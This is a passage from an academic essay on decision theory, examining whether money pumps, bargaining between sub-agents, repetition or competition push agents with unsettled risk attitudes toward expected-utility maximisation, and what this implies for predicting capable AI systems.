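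These firm preferences already violate independence. A gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing is worth about 1.82 by one weighting and 1.65 by the other, so the agent firmly prefers it to a sure $1 million. Independence requires the agent to keep this preference when each option is given only an 11 per cent chance, with the same outcome otherwise. The agent keeps it when that outcome is nothing, but loses it when the outcome is $1 million.

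Therefore, no multi-utility representation can describe this agent, because any set of utility functions produces preferences that satisfy independence. An agent undecided between two utility functions does satisfy independence, so if it has a gap between two lotteries, it still has one after we mix both with a third.

The agent's firm preferences can become gaps in this way, but they never reverse. Both weightings would have to produce the reversal, and r(p) = p is ordinary expected utility, which satisfies independence. If an agent is undecided between p² and p³ instead, its firm preferences can reverse. Under p³, the sure million is worth 1 against about 0.971 for the riskier option, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0013 against 0.002 for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Both weightings give the Allais pattern, so this agent firmly prefers the usual answer in each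 of Allais's choices, though it has gaps elsewhere.

### Paying to remove an option

In 1989, Mark Machina discussed a version of Allais's problem in which the agent chooses after some of the uncertainty has been resolved. Someone draws one of 100 tickets. The agent gets $1 million if the ticket is one of 89. If it is one of the other 11, the agent chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million.

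Before the draw, an agent settled on r(p) = p² prefers planning to decline the gamble. That plan guarantees $1 million, which is worth 1, while planning to accept the gamble is worth 0.9901. But if the agent reaches the choice, it prefers the gamble, because the gamble is then worth about 1.65 and the million is still worth only 1.

Suppose that before the draw, someone offers to remove the gamble for $1,000. What the agent does depends on how it plans:

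| Way of planning | Before the draw | If it reaches the choice | What it has chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: follow the plan that looks best now, without predicting later choices | refuses to pay, expecting to decline the gamble | takes the gamble | the lottery it ranked below the sure million |
| Sophisticated: predict later choices and treat them as fixed | pays | has only the million left | $999,000 for certain |
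| Resolute: make a plan and keep to it | refuses to pay | declines the gamble | $1 million for certain |

The sophisticated agent pays to remove an option that it could decline. If its utility is linear between $0 and $1 million, it would pay up to $9,900. Rachael Briggs makes a similar point about information, in a case that Buchak discusses. Suppose the agent can either commit to the sure million now, or collect a small bonus and learn whether its ticket is one of the 89 before choosing. A sophisticated agent turns down the bonus and the information, because it knows that the information might lead it to take the gamble.

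The agent undecided between p and p² is in a better position. It has no preference between paying and not paying, since $999,000 for certain is worth more than the riskier plan under one weighting and less under the other. It can refuse to pay and then take the gamble if it reaches the choice. Neither step goes against its preferences, and it ranks no other plan above the resulting one.

More generally, apart from ties, this agent never has to reject an option that maximises ordinary expected utility. It can therefore avoid dominated plans by using r(p) = p for every choice, although its preferences also allow it to do otherwise. An agent undecided between p² and p³ cannot avoid them this way. If it is sophisticated, it will pay the $1,000, because under both weightings it prefers the sure million before the draw and the gamble afterwards.

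### Gustafsson's sequential argument

This ticket draw illustrates the simplest argument for independence in Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (2020). If the agent would decline the gamble, it goes against its preference at the time of choice, and if it would take the gamble, it follows a plan that it finds worse than another. The argument assumes only that a rational agent does not follow an available plan when it prefers another, either before the draw or later, and that preferences are irrational if any possible situation would force the agent to be irrational.

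Allais choices alone do not tell us whether someone prefers the 10-in-11 gamble to a sure million. Gustafsson therefore gives another argument, which applies to anyone who firmly prefers the usual answers:

1. The agent strictly prefers the sure million in the first Allais choice and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. Gustafsson assumes that it prefers each by some margin, so it would still choose them after paying a small fee, say $1,000.
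2. A fair coin determines which choice the agent faces. In either case, it can pay $1,000 for the option it prefers or take the other for free.
3. The agent follows its preferences and pays the $1,000 whichever way the coin lands.
4. Before the toss, this plan gives it a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, minus $1,000 in every case.
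5. Taking the free option each time gives exactly the same chances, without the fee. Before the toss, the agent must therefore prefer that plan.

Even an agent that dislikes risk should find the last step acceptable, because the plans differ only in the fee. Buchak accepts a stronger principle about preferring better chances of better outcomes. If the fee goes to someone trying to exploit the agent, the case is a money pump.

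Even if these arguments succeed, they establish only part of independence. They rule out preference reversals, but expected utility theory also requires that a preference not disappear when the agent mixes both options with a third. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with an invented theory in which outcomes can be good, neutral or "cancelling". It values a lottery at the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or at zero if the result is negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed with a 50% chance of a cancelling outcome, both lotteries are worth zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and never reverses a preference in the way Gustafsson's arguments rule out, but it isn't expected utility theory.

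Gustafsson adds transitivity and a stronger dominance principle to show that a preference must not turn into indifference. He assumes completeness to rule out its turning into a gap. This assumption matters for the agent undecided between p and p², because that agent violates independence when its preferences turn into gaps. In the 2020 paper, Gustafsson says that arguments of this kind do not seem able to establish completeness. He later offered a money pump for completeness, but an agent that keeps track of what it has turned down can resist it.

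### Seidenfeld's case for dropping completeness instead

According to the journal's *Editors' Note*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* that abandoning independence leads to a kind of incoherence over a series of choices, while Levi's particular way of abandoning ordering (complete and transitive preferences) does not. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also conclude that independence is necessary to prevent a form of Dutch book when choices come in sequence.

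The difficulty is clearest when an agent finds two options equally good. Suppose an agent values every dollar equally and weights probabilities by p². If a coin lands heads, the agent gets $100. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure $25 and a second toss for $100 or nothing. The second toss is worth exactly $25 to the agent, so it is indifferent between the two.

Before the first toss, however, the agent prefers to plan on taking the second. That plan gives it a 75 per cent chance of $100, worth $56.25, while planning to take the $25 gives it an even chance of $100 or $25, worth $43.75. If it reasons backwards from the later choice and treats equally good options as interchangeable, it gets two different values for the same situation. An agent whose preferences satisfy independence always gets one value, because replacing part of a lottery with something equally good doesn't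 change the lottery's value.

Rabinowicz questioned whether we may substitute options in this way just because the agent will be indifferent between them later, since the agent could use its original plan to break the tie. Seidenfeld replied that if an agent with tie-breaking rules reasons backwards, its preference between the two options must change at some choice points, so its indifference is not stable.

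Tie-breaking would save this agent $12.50 in value, but it stops working if the sure sum rises to $26, because on tails the agent then strictly prefers the $26 to the toss. Before the first toss, the prospect of taking the $26 reduces the value of the agent's position from $56.25 to $44.50, so a sophisticated agent would pay up to $11.75 to prevent the offer.

By contrast, an agent undecided between the utility functions x and √x has no preference between the $26 and the toss, either before or after the coin lands. Planning to take the toss is worth more under x (75 against 63), while planning to take the $26 is worth more under √x (about 7.55 against 7.5). The agent may choose either plan and carry it out, and it does not need to pay to remove the $26. There is also no reason to treat the options as interchangeable, since the agent is not indifferent between them.

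Even so, coherence in Seidenfeld's sense does not protect an agent from every loss. An agent that follows Levi's rule but forgets earlier offers can lose money by swapping $40 for a toss and then swapping the toss for $30.

In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Katie Steele defends a version of Seidenfeld's argument. She criticises Hammond's earlier argument for expected utility and replaces it with one closer to a Dutch book, but she thinks Seidenfeld's argument is still relevant for philosophers who deny that such a sure loss matters. She takes its crux to be how we model future choices when the agent is indifferent between the options, and on this reading she finds it much more persuasive than others have thought. She also considers ways to resist his conclusion.

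### Must an agent start afresh at each choice?

Two replies appeared alongside Seidenfeld's article. McClennen (1988), in *Ordering and Independence*, favoured giving up independence rather than ordering. Hammond (1988), in *Orderly Decision Theory*, argued against giving up either. They disagree largely about how a rational agent should treat its own later choices.

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, sets out three principles from which McClennen later showed that expected utility theory follows, given some technical assumptions:

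- **Agreement between trees and plans.** The agent chooses as it would if it picked one complete plan at the start.
- **Dynamic separability.** At each later point, the agent treats the remaining choices as if they were a new problem.
- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent does not make plans that it can foresee it will not carry out.

Few people object to dynamic consistency, but the other two principles conflict for the p² agent in the ticket draw. The agent should decline the gamble if it looks at whole plans, but take it if it starts afresh when it reaches the choice. Hammond concludes that preferences like these are irrational. Sophisticated agents give up agreement between trees and plans, and resolute agents give up separability. McClennen defends a restricted form of resolute choice. Rabinowicz argues that sophisticated and resolute choice can be reconciled. Machina thinks dynamic separability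 is so close to independence that assuming it begs the question.

The memory rule that protects agents with gaps also conflicts with dynamic separability, because what such an agent has turned down affects what it will accept later. But the rule only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. The resolute p² agent, however, must refuse a gamble it values at 1.65 and keep a million it values at 1, so it must be able to act against its present preference or have some way for its plan to change that preference.

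This difference matters less if the agent can commit in advance. An agent that can remove the gamble for free will do so before the draw and get its sure million. It loses money only when commitment is costly, and then it has a reason to look for cheaper ways to commit. It could also avoid the cost by changing its preferences to satisfy independence, but the money pump does not show that this would be the better solution.

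Buchak holds that either sophisticated or resolute choice can make risk-weighted preferences rational over time. On one view of agency, the self at each moment makes its own decisions and can influence later selves only as it might influence other people. On this view, no one can choose the plan "refuse to pay, then decline the gamble", because the present self controls only the first part. Briggs replies that the plan is still available, since the agent can perform each action in it.

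Buchak compares the situation to a game in which two people each respond as well as they can to the other and end up with a result that both find worse than another possible result. On the usual view, neither has acted irrationally. But if the agent's selves can act together in a way that two people cannot, Buchak thinks resolute choice may be the better option. She accepts that choosing a dominated plan is irrational when a better one is truly available.

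This is a reasonable defence against the charge that each choice is irrational, but the sophisticated agent still ends up $1,000 poorer than a resolute one would. That loss matters for predicting whether such agents will change under pressure, even if none of their choices is irrational.

### Filling gaps can create the weakness

An agent that fills its gaps by cautious expected utility can have the same problem. One example is the agent with the exponential and power functions that gives the usual answers in Allais's common-ratio problem. Suppose it has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing.

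Before finding out whether it will reach the choice, the agent prefers a plan to take the gamble, which it values at about 535, to a plan to take the sure 3,000, which it values at 530. But if it reaches the choice, it will take the sure 3,000, because it then values the gamble at only 2,904. A sophisticated agent would therefore accept a cut in the gamble's prize from 4,000 to 3,970 to have the sure 3,000 removed, since its position would then be worth about 531 instead of 530. Yet it could have had the same chance of the full 4,000 by keeping both options and choosing the gamble.

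Before it filled its gaps, the agent had no preference between the sure 3,000 and the gamble at either stage. It could have planned to take the gamble and then taken it without going against any preference. Caution made its preferences complete but exposed it to a loss that it could previously avoid. Caution does not create this exposure if the same utility function always gives the lowest valuation, as √x does for the agent undecided between x and √x.

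A similar problem arises for agents with unsettled beliefs. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a rule that values each gamble by its lowest expected utility under any probability the agent takes seriously. They prove that if the rule favours each bet in a finite collection over not betting, the bets cannot add up to a sure loss. But the rule violates independence, and they point out that it leads to incoherence when choices come in sequence. A test that offers separate bets and adds up the results can therefore miss a weakness that appears only when the agent has to predict its own later choices.

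Levi's use of security to break ties could also lead an agent to plan one thing and do another. In the ticket draw, suppose the 89 tickets pay nothing instead of $1 million. If neither the sure million nor the gamble is better by all the agent's utility functions, it may plan to take the gamble, because either plan could leave it with nothing and so security does not break the tie. If it then reaches the choice, the tie-breaker selects the million. But the agent does not prefer the million, so it can keep to its plan by dropping the tie-breaker. An agent whose preferences include caution would have to act against them to keep to its plan.

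### Are risk-weighted preferences rational?

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows, if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Adding detail is often sensible. Thoma describes someone who would normally rather watch a film about Venice than be bored at home, but who would prefer boredom after narrowly missing a trip there. These preferences seem to violate independence until we count disappointment as part of the outcome.

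Pettigrew's method treats the same prize in different lotteries as different outcomes. It multiplies the prize's utility by its weight in that lottery, then divides by its probability. In the riskier option of the first Allais choice, $1 million has a probability of 0.89 and the p² agent gives it a weight of 0.9701, so its new utility is 1.09. The $5 million has a probability of 0.10 and a weight of 0.01, so its new utility is 0.2. The probability-weighted average of the new utilities is 0.9901, which matches the option's risk-weighted utility.

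Buchak grants that Pettigrew's method solves an earlier problem by grouping outcomes with equal utility. But she objects that the new utilities don't represent anything recognisable in the agent's preferences. In this case, they rank $5 million below $1 million. Subtracting 1 from all the original utilities should make no difference, but it changes the new utilities to about −2 for nothing, 0 for $1 million and 0.1 for $5 million, so that $5 million is now the best of the three.

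Redescription would also make the convergence claim less informative. If the utility of $1 million can change with every lottery that contains it, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does little to help us predict its next choice. Redescription also doesn't change behaviour in the ticket draw, where a sophisticated agent still pays to remove the gamble.

Pettigrew's other argument concerns estimates. His blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes the worry that the preferences of an agent that violates expected utility theory do not match its estimates of what its options are worth. Buchak illustrates the argument with three options, measured in utility: a bet that pays 100 on heads, a bet that pays 100 on tails, and no bet, which is worth 50. An expected-utility maximiser values each at 50. An agent with r(p) = p² values the two bets at 25 each. However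 the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected-utility maximiser and 6,250 for the other agent, so the other agent's valuations are less accurate.

Buchak replies that the agent doesn't choose a worse option as a result, since it declines both bets. She also denies that the value of an option is an estimate of how well it will turn out. For an agent that cares more about bad results, overestimating an option that turns out to be worthless is worse than underestimating one that turns out well. Adding up squared errors treats these mistakes alike, which assumes part of what is in dispute. But she accepts, as a drawback of her theory, that it cannot describe an agent as simply trying to estimate the values of its options accurately.

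Philosophers also dispute whether risk-weighted agents would make Allais choices in ordinary life, where they face many other risks. Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that Buchak's theory has trouble explaining Allais choices once outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. Buchak gave two replies, and *No escape from Allais* (2019) sets out technical and philosophical problems with both.

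A single extra coin toss shows the difficulty. Suppose the p² agent's other affairs have an even chance of adding 10 to its utility, whichever lottery it chooses. In the first Allais choice, the sure million now gives it a total utility of 1 or 11, which it values at 3.5. It values the riskier option with the same toss at about 3.54, so it takes the riskier option. It does the same in the second choice, and no longer shows the Allais pattern. Because the p and p² weightings now agree, the agent undecided between them also prefers the riskier option in both choices. It no longer has a gap in the first choice, although it still hasn't decided how to weight probabilities.

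## Do bargaining, repetition or competition close the gaps?

An agent that nobody can exploit may still have reasons to settle its attitude to risk. Bargaining between its conflicting attitudes might produce a compromise, or the attitudes might come to agree when the agent faces the same gamble many times. Competitors with other attitudes might also grow faster than it does.

### A contract between sub-agents

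We can picture an agent with preference gaps as a committee of sub-agents, each with one of the agent's utility functions. The committee accepts a trade only if no sub-agent vetoes it. Wentworth once thought such a committee could keep its gaps without loss, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the sub-agents would gain by giving up some of their vetoes.

In one example, two people share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy more than either and the other likes it less than either. They will never replace mushroom with anchovy, or anchovy with pepperoni, because one of them objects to each swap. If each gives up one veto, they can make both swaps, which together replace mushroom with pepperoni.

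The agent undecided between the utility functions x and √x can make a similar deal. Suppose it is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, it holds $30 and can swap the money for a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. In the other, it holds the coin toss and can swap it for $40. The √x sub-agent vetoes the first swap, and the x sub-agent vetoes the second.

| Contract | Result | Value by x | Value by √x |
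|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | even chance of $30 or the toss | 40 | 5.24 |
| Both give them up | even chance of the toss or $40 | 45 | 5.66 |

The chance of ending up with the toss is one half either way, and the contract turns the $30 into $40.

A simple exchange of vetoes doesn't always work. If the agent is three times as likely to start with the toss as with the $30, the exchange lowers the value measured by x from 45 to 42.5, so the x sub-agent will refuse. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the sub-agents draw lots in advance, so that the x sub-agent gives up its veto with a probability of one third. The agent then gives up the toss exactly as often as it acquires it. The value measured by x rises from 45 to 47.5, and the value measured by √x rises from 5.12 to 5.33.

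This method can work whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. They argue that while any such trio of options remains, the sub-agents can gain from a further contract, so they will stop only when a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. An unsettled attitude to risk always produces such trios, because an agent with no preference between a gamble and a sure sum usually has none between the gamble and a slightly larger sure sum.

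They offer the argument as a sketch and list several of its assumptions, including that the sub-agents agree about how likely each offer is and that every relevant offer has some chance of coming up. In the discussion that followed, one reader added that contracts may cost more than they are worth, and that bargainers with private information often fail to reach deals that would benefit them both.

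### Are the vetoes short-sighted?

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the loss comes from the veto rule, not the gaps. Under that rule, each sub-agent compares an offer only with what the agent holds now, ignoring where the swap might lead. An agent that compares whole plans, as Thornley's own choice rule requires, would never refuse both swaps in the example, because making both is better by both functions. It would still have a choice of plans, since ending with the toss in both situations is best by x and ending with a sure sum in both is best by √x.

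Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can assign probabilities to future offers. Suppose the agent holds $30, can swap it for the toss, and thinks there is an even chance that someone will then offer $40 for the toss. A plan to accept both offers is worth 45 by x and 5.66 by √x, compared with 30 and 5.48 for keeping the $30, so the agent has reason to make the first swap. If the chance of the second offer is below about 36 per cent, the plan is still better by x but worse by √x, and the agent loses nothing by its own standards if it keeps the $30.

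An agent that cannot look ahead may still miss the $40. But Thornley argues that it will not know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their sub-agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. They suggest that this combination makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the agent's preferences beforehand. Such shaping is a real pressure, but it differs from the one in the usual convergence argument, where capable agents notice and correct their own losses.

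Even a far-sighted designer does not always gain by filling a gap. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between $40 and the $100 toss. Half the time, taking the toss would lead to an offer of $41. The other half, taking the $40 would lead to an offer of a $101 toss. Whichever option the designer makes it prefer, the agent misses an improvement half the time. Filling the gap can reduce these losses only if one situation is more likely than the other.

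Wentworth's stronger point is about an agent that could fill its gaps without losing anything. In Thornley's examples, the agent never prefers to keep its gaps, so it has no reason to resist a change that removes them. Thornley accepts that this is an unsolved problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last. Gaps might therefore disappear by accident or design even if nothing forces an agent to give them up.

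### Which bargain would they strike?

Suppose the sub-agents bargain and can choose any complete plan or random mixture of plans. If no other plan would help one sub-agent without hurting the other, their plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Conversely, any fixed positive weights give a completion that maximises a single utility function, such as x + k√x.

The weights are still open, and they determine how the agent chooses between a sure $40 and the $100 toss:

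| k | Value of the toss | Value of $40 | Certainty equivalent of the toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 46.3 | $48.07 | the toss |
| 5 | 75 | 71.6 | $42.43 | the toss |
| 10 | 100 | 103.2 | $38.20 | $40 |
| 100 | 550 | 672.5 | $27.32 | $40 |

The choice changes when k is about 7.55, but nothing in expected utility theory favours one side of that line.

Theories of bargaining can select a deal, but the deal depends on what the sub-agents would get without one. In John Nash's solution, the parties maximise the product of their gains over having no deal. If the sub-agents would otherwise get nothing, they agree to a lottery with a 39 per cent chance of the toss and a 61 per cent chance of the $40. If they would otherwise keep $30, they take the $40 for certain. So an agent's attitude to risk could depend on what it happened to own when its sub-agents made their contract.

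Bargaining can therefore lead the agent to maximise expected utility, but only because these sub-agents already do so, and it does not determine the agent's attitude to risk. If one sub-agent weighted probabilities by p², a contract that used this weighting could fill all the gaps in the agent's preferences, and the resulting preferences would violate independence.

### One bet or a hundred

Repetition can affect an agent's choices because attitudes that conflict over one gamble may align on a long series of them. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) described offering his lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The series has an average total gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

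Here is what one bet and 100 bets are worth, as sure gains or losses, to agents with different attitudes:

| Attitude | One bet | 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Values every dollar equally | +$50 | +$5,000 |
| Counts each dollar of overall loss as 2.5 dollars | −$10 | +$5,000 |
| Values every dollar equally but weights probabilities by p² | −$25 | +$4,155 |
| Has the utility function −e^(−0.01x), where x is the total gain | −$35.54 | −$3,554 |

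Suppose an agent is undecided between valuing every dollar equally and giving losses extra weight. These attitudes disagree about taking the bet once, which leaves a gap in the agent's preferences. Repetition closes the gap, because both attitudes favour taking the bet twice or 100 times.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot accept the series if it would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. Such an agent would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before, so it must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof does not apply to the agent that counts losses extra, because that agent accepts a further bet once it is $100 ahead. The agent that weights probabilities by p² can refuse a single bet at any wealth but accept three or more because it violates independence. Chew and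 Epstein (1987), in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, showed that theories more general than expected utility allow this pattern.

The agent with exponential utility rejects the bets no matter how many it is offered. It has constant absolute risk aversion, so its willingness to take a bet does not depend on how much it already has. It therefore treats the hundredth bet like the first, and 100 independent bets are exactly 100 times as bad for it as one. An agent undecided between this attitude and valuing every dollar equally has a gap however long the series is.

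*Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) showed that expected-utility maximisers often accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse singly. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid 2002) found that they accept once the series is long enough, provided that their utility keeps rising with wealth and does not fall too steeply with losses. The exponential agent's utility falls too steeply. The chance of losing all 100 bets is only 1 in 2^100, but the utility of that $10,000 loss is about −2^144, which is enough to outweigh all the possible gains.

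### Does a long run of choices settle the matter?

The agent undecided between x and √x has a gap between a sure $40 and the $100 toss. Suppose it will face this choice four times and learn no results until the end. By √x, four tosses are worth 13.38, three tosses and one sure $40 are worth 13.34, and four sure sums of $40 are worth 12.65. Four tosses are also best by x, so the agent now clearly prefers to take the toss every time. An agent that values every dollar equally and weights probabilities by p² needs eight repetitions to have the same preference.

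But the underlying attitudes have not changed. If the agent learns the results as it goes and loses the first three tosses, it reaches the last choice with the same gap as before.

Thoma's *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019) uses this kind of reasoning against Buchak's theory. Thoma argues that if rational agents choose by looking at extended courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory, and that if they consider smaller groups of choices separately, the theory no longer describes a steady attitude to risk.

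Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that many disagreements remain. In one example, an agent chooses between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1 per cent chance of curing 101. If the agent's utility is the square root of the number cured, it needs more than 2,540 repetitions before it prefers taking the gamble every time. If its utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the number cured, it needs at least 5,060. Few people face the same choice that often, although other independent gambles in a person's life can have a similar effect.

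Wilkinson also points out that a long history of small gambles does not settle a choice with very high stakes. After 100 of the $100 tosses, the undecided agent still has a preference gap between a sure $400,000 and a coin toss for $1 million. If an agent considers only the choices still to come, its attitude to risk matters again as it nears the last one.

But one of his theorems is too broad. It implies that if absolute risk aversion always rises or always falls with wealth, an expected-utility maximiser will accept Samuelson's bet when the series is long enough. The utility function −e^(−0.01x) − e^(−0.001x) is a counterexample. Its absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, but each extra bet lowers expected utility through the first term more than it raises it through the second, so the agent refuses a series of any length. Hammarlid's condition on losses rules out such cases.

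Repetition thus pushes many agents towards near-neutrality about small independent risks, but not towards satisfying the axioms, since an agent that violates independence can make the same choices in a long series as one that satisfies it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion, argues that such systems would have no reason to abandon that attitude. They satisfy all four axioms, and repeating a choice does not change how they make it.

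### Many copies making the same choice

Even a one-off choice may resemble a repeated one if many similar agents face it. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, applies this idea to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an option partly by what choosing it would indicate about the rest of the world. If an agent takes a gamble, that is evidence that others who think like it will take similar gambles. An agent that cares about the total good everywhere should therefore compare many gambles with many safe choices.

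Suppose an agent can either rescue one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. If utility is the square root of the total number rescued, the safe option is better for one agent acting alone. But if 1,000 agents will all choose alike, with independent results, gambling is better.

With finitely many agents, the argument has the same exceptions as ordinary repetition. Wilkinson thinks it becomes much stronger if the universe contains infinitely many similar agents, as some leading theories in cosmology predict. He compares two infinite outcomes by adding up the value of each within a region of space and time and letting the region grow. If the gamble has the higher expected value, then with probability 1 the total from gambling eventually overtakes the total from playing safe and stays ahead. Any theory that ranks an option higher when its outcome is certain to be better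 must then rank the gamble higher. The result holds even if a minority of agents tend to choose the opposite way.

Forethought claims that constant absolute risk aversion is immune to arguments from many copies. This holds for any finite number of independent choices, but Wilkinson's infinite version of the argument weakens the claim because it does not depend on the agent's attitude to risk. The infinite version applies only to agents that accept evidential decision theory and care about value wherever it occurs. An agent can ignore the argument if it follows causal decision theory, which counts only what its choice brings about, or if it cares only about its own winnings.

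### Who survives in competition?

Competition can favour some attitudes to risk even if the agents themselves see no reason to change. Suppose several agents each start with $1 and repeatedly bet on a coin toss at Samuelson's odds, winning twice their stake or losing it. They can stake any share of their wealth, and they reinvest all they have. Each chooses the share that maximises its own expected utility:

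| Utility function | Share staked | After a win | After a loss | Wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | all | triples | gone | $0 |
| √x | half | doubles | halves | $1 |
| log x | a quarter | up 50% | down 25% | $361 |

Each result multiplies the agent's wealth, so it adds to the logarithm of that wealth. Over many rounds, the logarithm's average growth per round approaches its expected value. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm will therefore almost certainly overtake one that always stakes a different share.

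Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that maximizing the geometric mean is virtually certain to win in the long run, but denied that everyone should therefore do it. After 100 rounds, the agent staking a quarter is richer than the one staking half about 96 per cent of the time. But the square-root agent cares about the rare lucky runs that would make it enormously rich. Its expected utility is about 361 if it stakes half and only about 85 if it stakes a quarter.

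The agent undecided between x and √x could not match the logarithmic agent merely by filling its gaps. Those gaps concern only stakes between half and all of its wealth, and every stake in that range leads to slower growth than the logarithmic agent's stake of a quarter. To stake a quarter, the undecided agent would have to act against a preference it already has, because both of its utility functions rank staking half above staking a quarter.

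In a 1992 model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, traders save part of their wealth each period and divide those savings among assets that pay off in different states of the world. If everyone saves the same share, a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs comes to dominate those who invest differently.

The condition about saving matters. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin and split the pool in proportion to their stakes on the winning side. The first puts half of their savings on each side, as a logarithmic investor would, while the second puts 60 per cent on heads and 40 per cent on tails. If both save the same share of their wealth, the second trader's wealth falls by about 2 per cent a round relative to the first's. But if the second saves 95 per cent and the first saves 90 per cent, the second gains about 3.4 per cent a round relative to the first and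 eventually owns nearly everything.

In a later paper (2006), Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save. They assumed that traders could insure against every risk and that the economy's total resources stayed within fixed limits. Under those conditions, survival depends on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk. When traders cannot insure against every risk, those with inaccurate beliefs may survive.

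Competition therefore favours one risk attitude only in special circumstances, and even then it rewards agents for how they invest, regardless of their reasons. A trader who stakes a quarter of their wealth out of habit does as well as one who maximises expected logarithmic utility, even if the first trader's other preferences are incoherent. A trader who consistently maximises the expected square root of wealth falls behind both, even though they satisfy all four axioms.

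## What follows for predictions about capable AI systems?

Bales rejects all three premises of the argument for the convergence claim: that every axiom has a working money pump, that capable systems will avoid all such pumps, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. His objections weaken the claim in general, but only some give reason to expect a capable system to keep an unsettled attitude to risk.

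### An axiom without a money pump

Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case, which Bales takes from Gustafsson, involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus a penny to B, it must prefer A minus a penny to every such gamble, so it will pay a penny to avoid a chance of C, whether that chance is 10 per cent or one in a trillion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent pays a fixed price for an arbitrarily small benefit but never suffers a guaranteed loss.

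He doubts that capable systems would always avoid it. A system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might pay for even the smallest reduction in that risk. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would still have to judge whether this was the best use of the money, given that the swindler might be lying.

The agent undecided between the utility functions x and √x also violates continuity, because any risk of getting nothing removes its preference for $50 over the coin toss for $100. But it does not have this weakness. It will firmly prefer $49.99 to the risky $50 only if the risk is above 0.02 per cent. Below that, the risky $50 has the higher expected utility under x.

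Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he does not develop the point. Thornley argues that the argument fails, but Bales notes that Thornley is asking a different question, namely whether advanced systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales asks whether expected utility would be a good model of their behaviour. He therefore defines preferences by behaviour, so that preferring A to B means being disposed to choose A when both are on offer.

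This definition allows few gaps in preferences, because a system that has to choose will always be disposed to do something. But it doesn't guarantee that a utility function will fit. If the undecided agent's gaps count as indifference, its preferences become complete but intransitive, so no single utility function fits them.

### Which weaknesses are worth removing?

Successful organisations can have exploitable preferences. Bales imagines a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they decide by majority vote, the board's preferences form a cycle. Many boards vote this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the weakness rarely does them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

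To run a money pump, someone has to know the victim's preferences, want to exploit the victim and control the goods being traded. Someone who can do this may also have easier methods, such as lying, making threats or using better knowledge of the stock market. An AI system that satisfied all four axioms would be no safer from these methods than one that didn't.

Removing every weakness also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at something else, and maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the system distinguishes many possible states of the world. A system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to leave a weakness in place. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it has to change one of these preferences to make its successor's consistent. If the successor prefers A to C instead, it would pay to swap C for A, which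 the original system considers a change for the worse.

That last drawback does not apply to preference gaps. Suppose the undecided agent builds a successor that always follows √x. The successor will pay a dollar to swap the toss for $40, which leaves it with $39. The original agent has no preference between $39 and the toss, so it has no reason to object. Filling the gaps may also save computation, since the successor evaluates each option by one function instead of two. Bales's argument therefore weakens the reason to fill gaps without giving a system much reason to keep them.

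He thinks a weaker version of the premise may survive. Development may push AI systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they often encounter and where someone is likely to exploit them. If so, a system might learn to value the small gambles it handles every day consistently and still have no settled attitude to rare gambles with very high stakes.

### How little a utility function predicts

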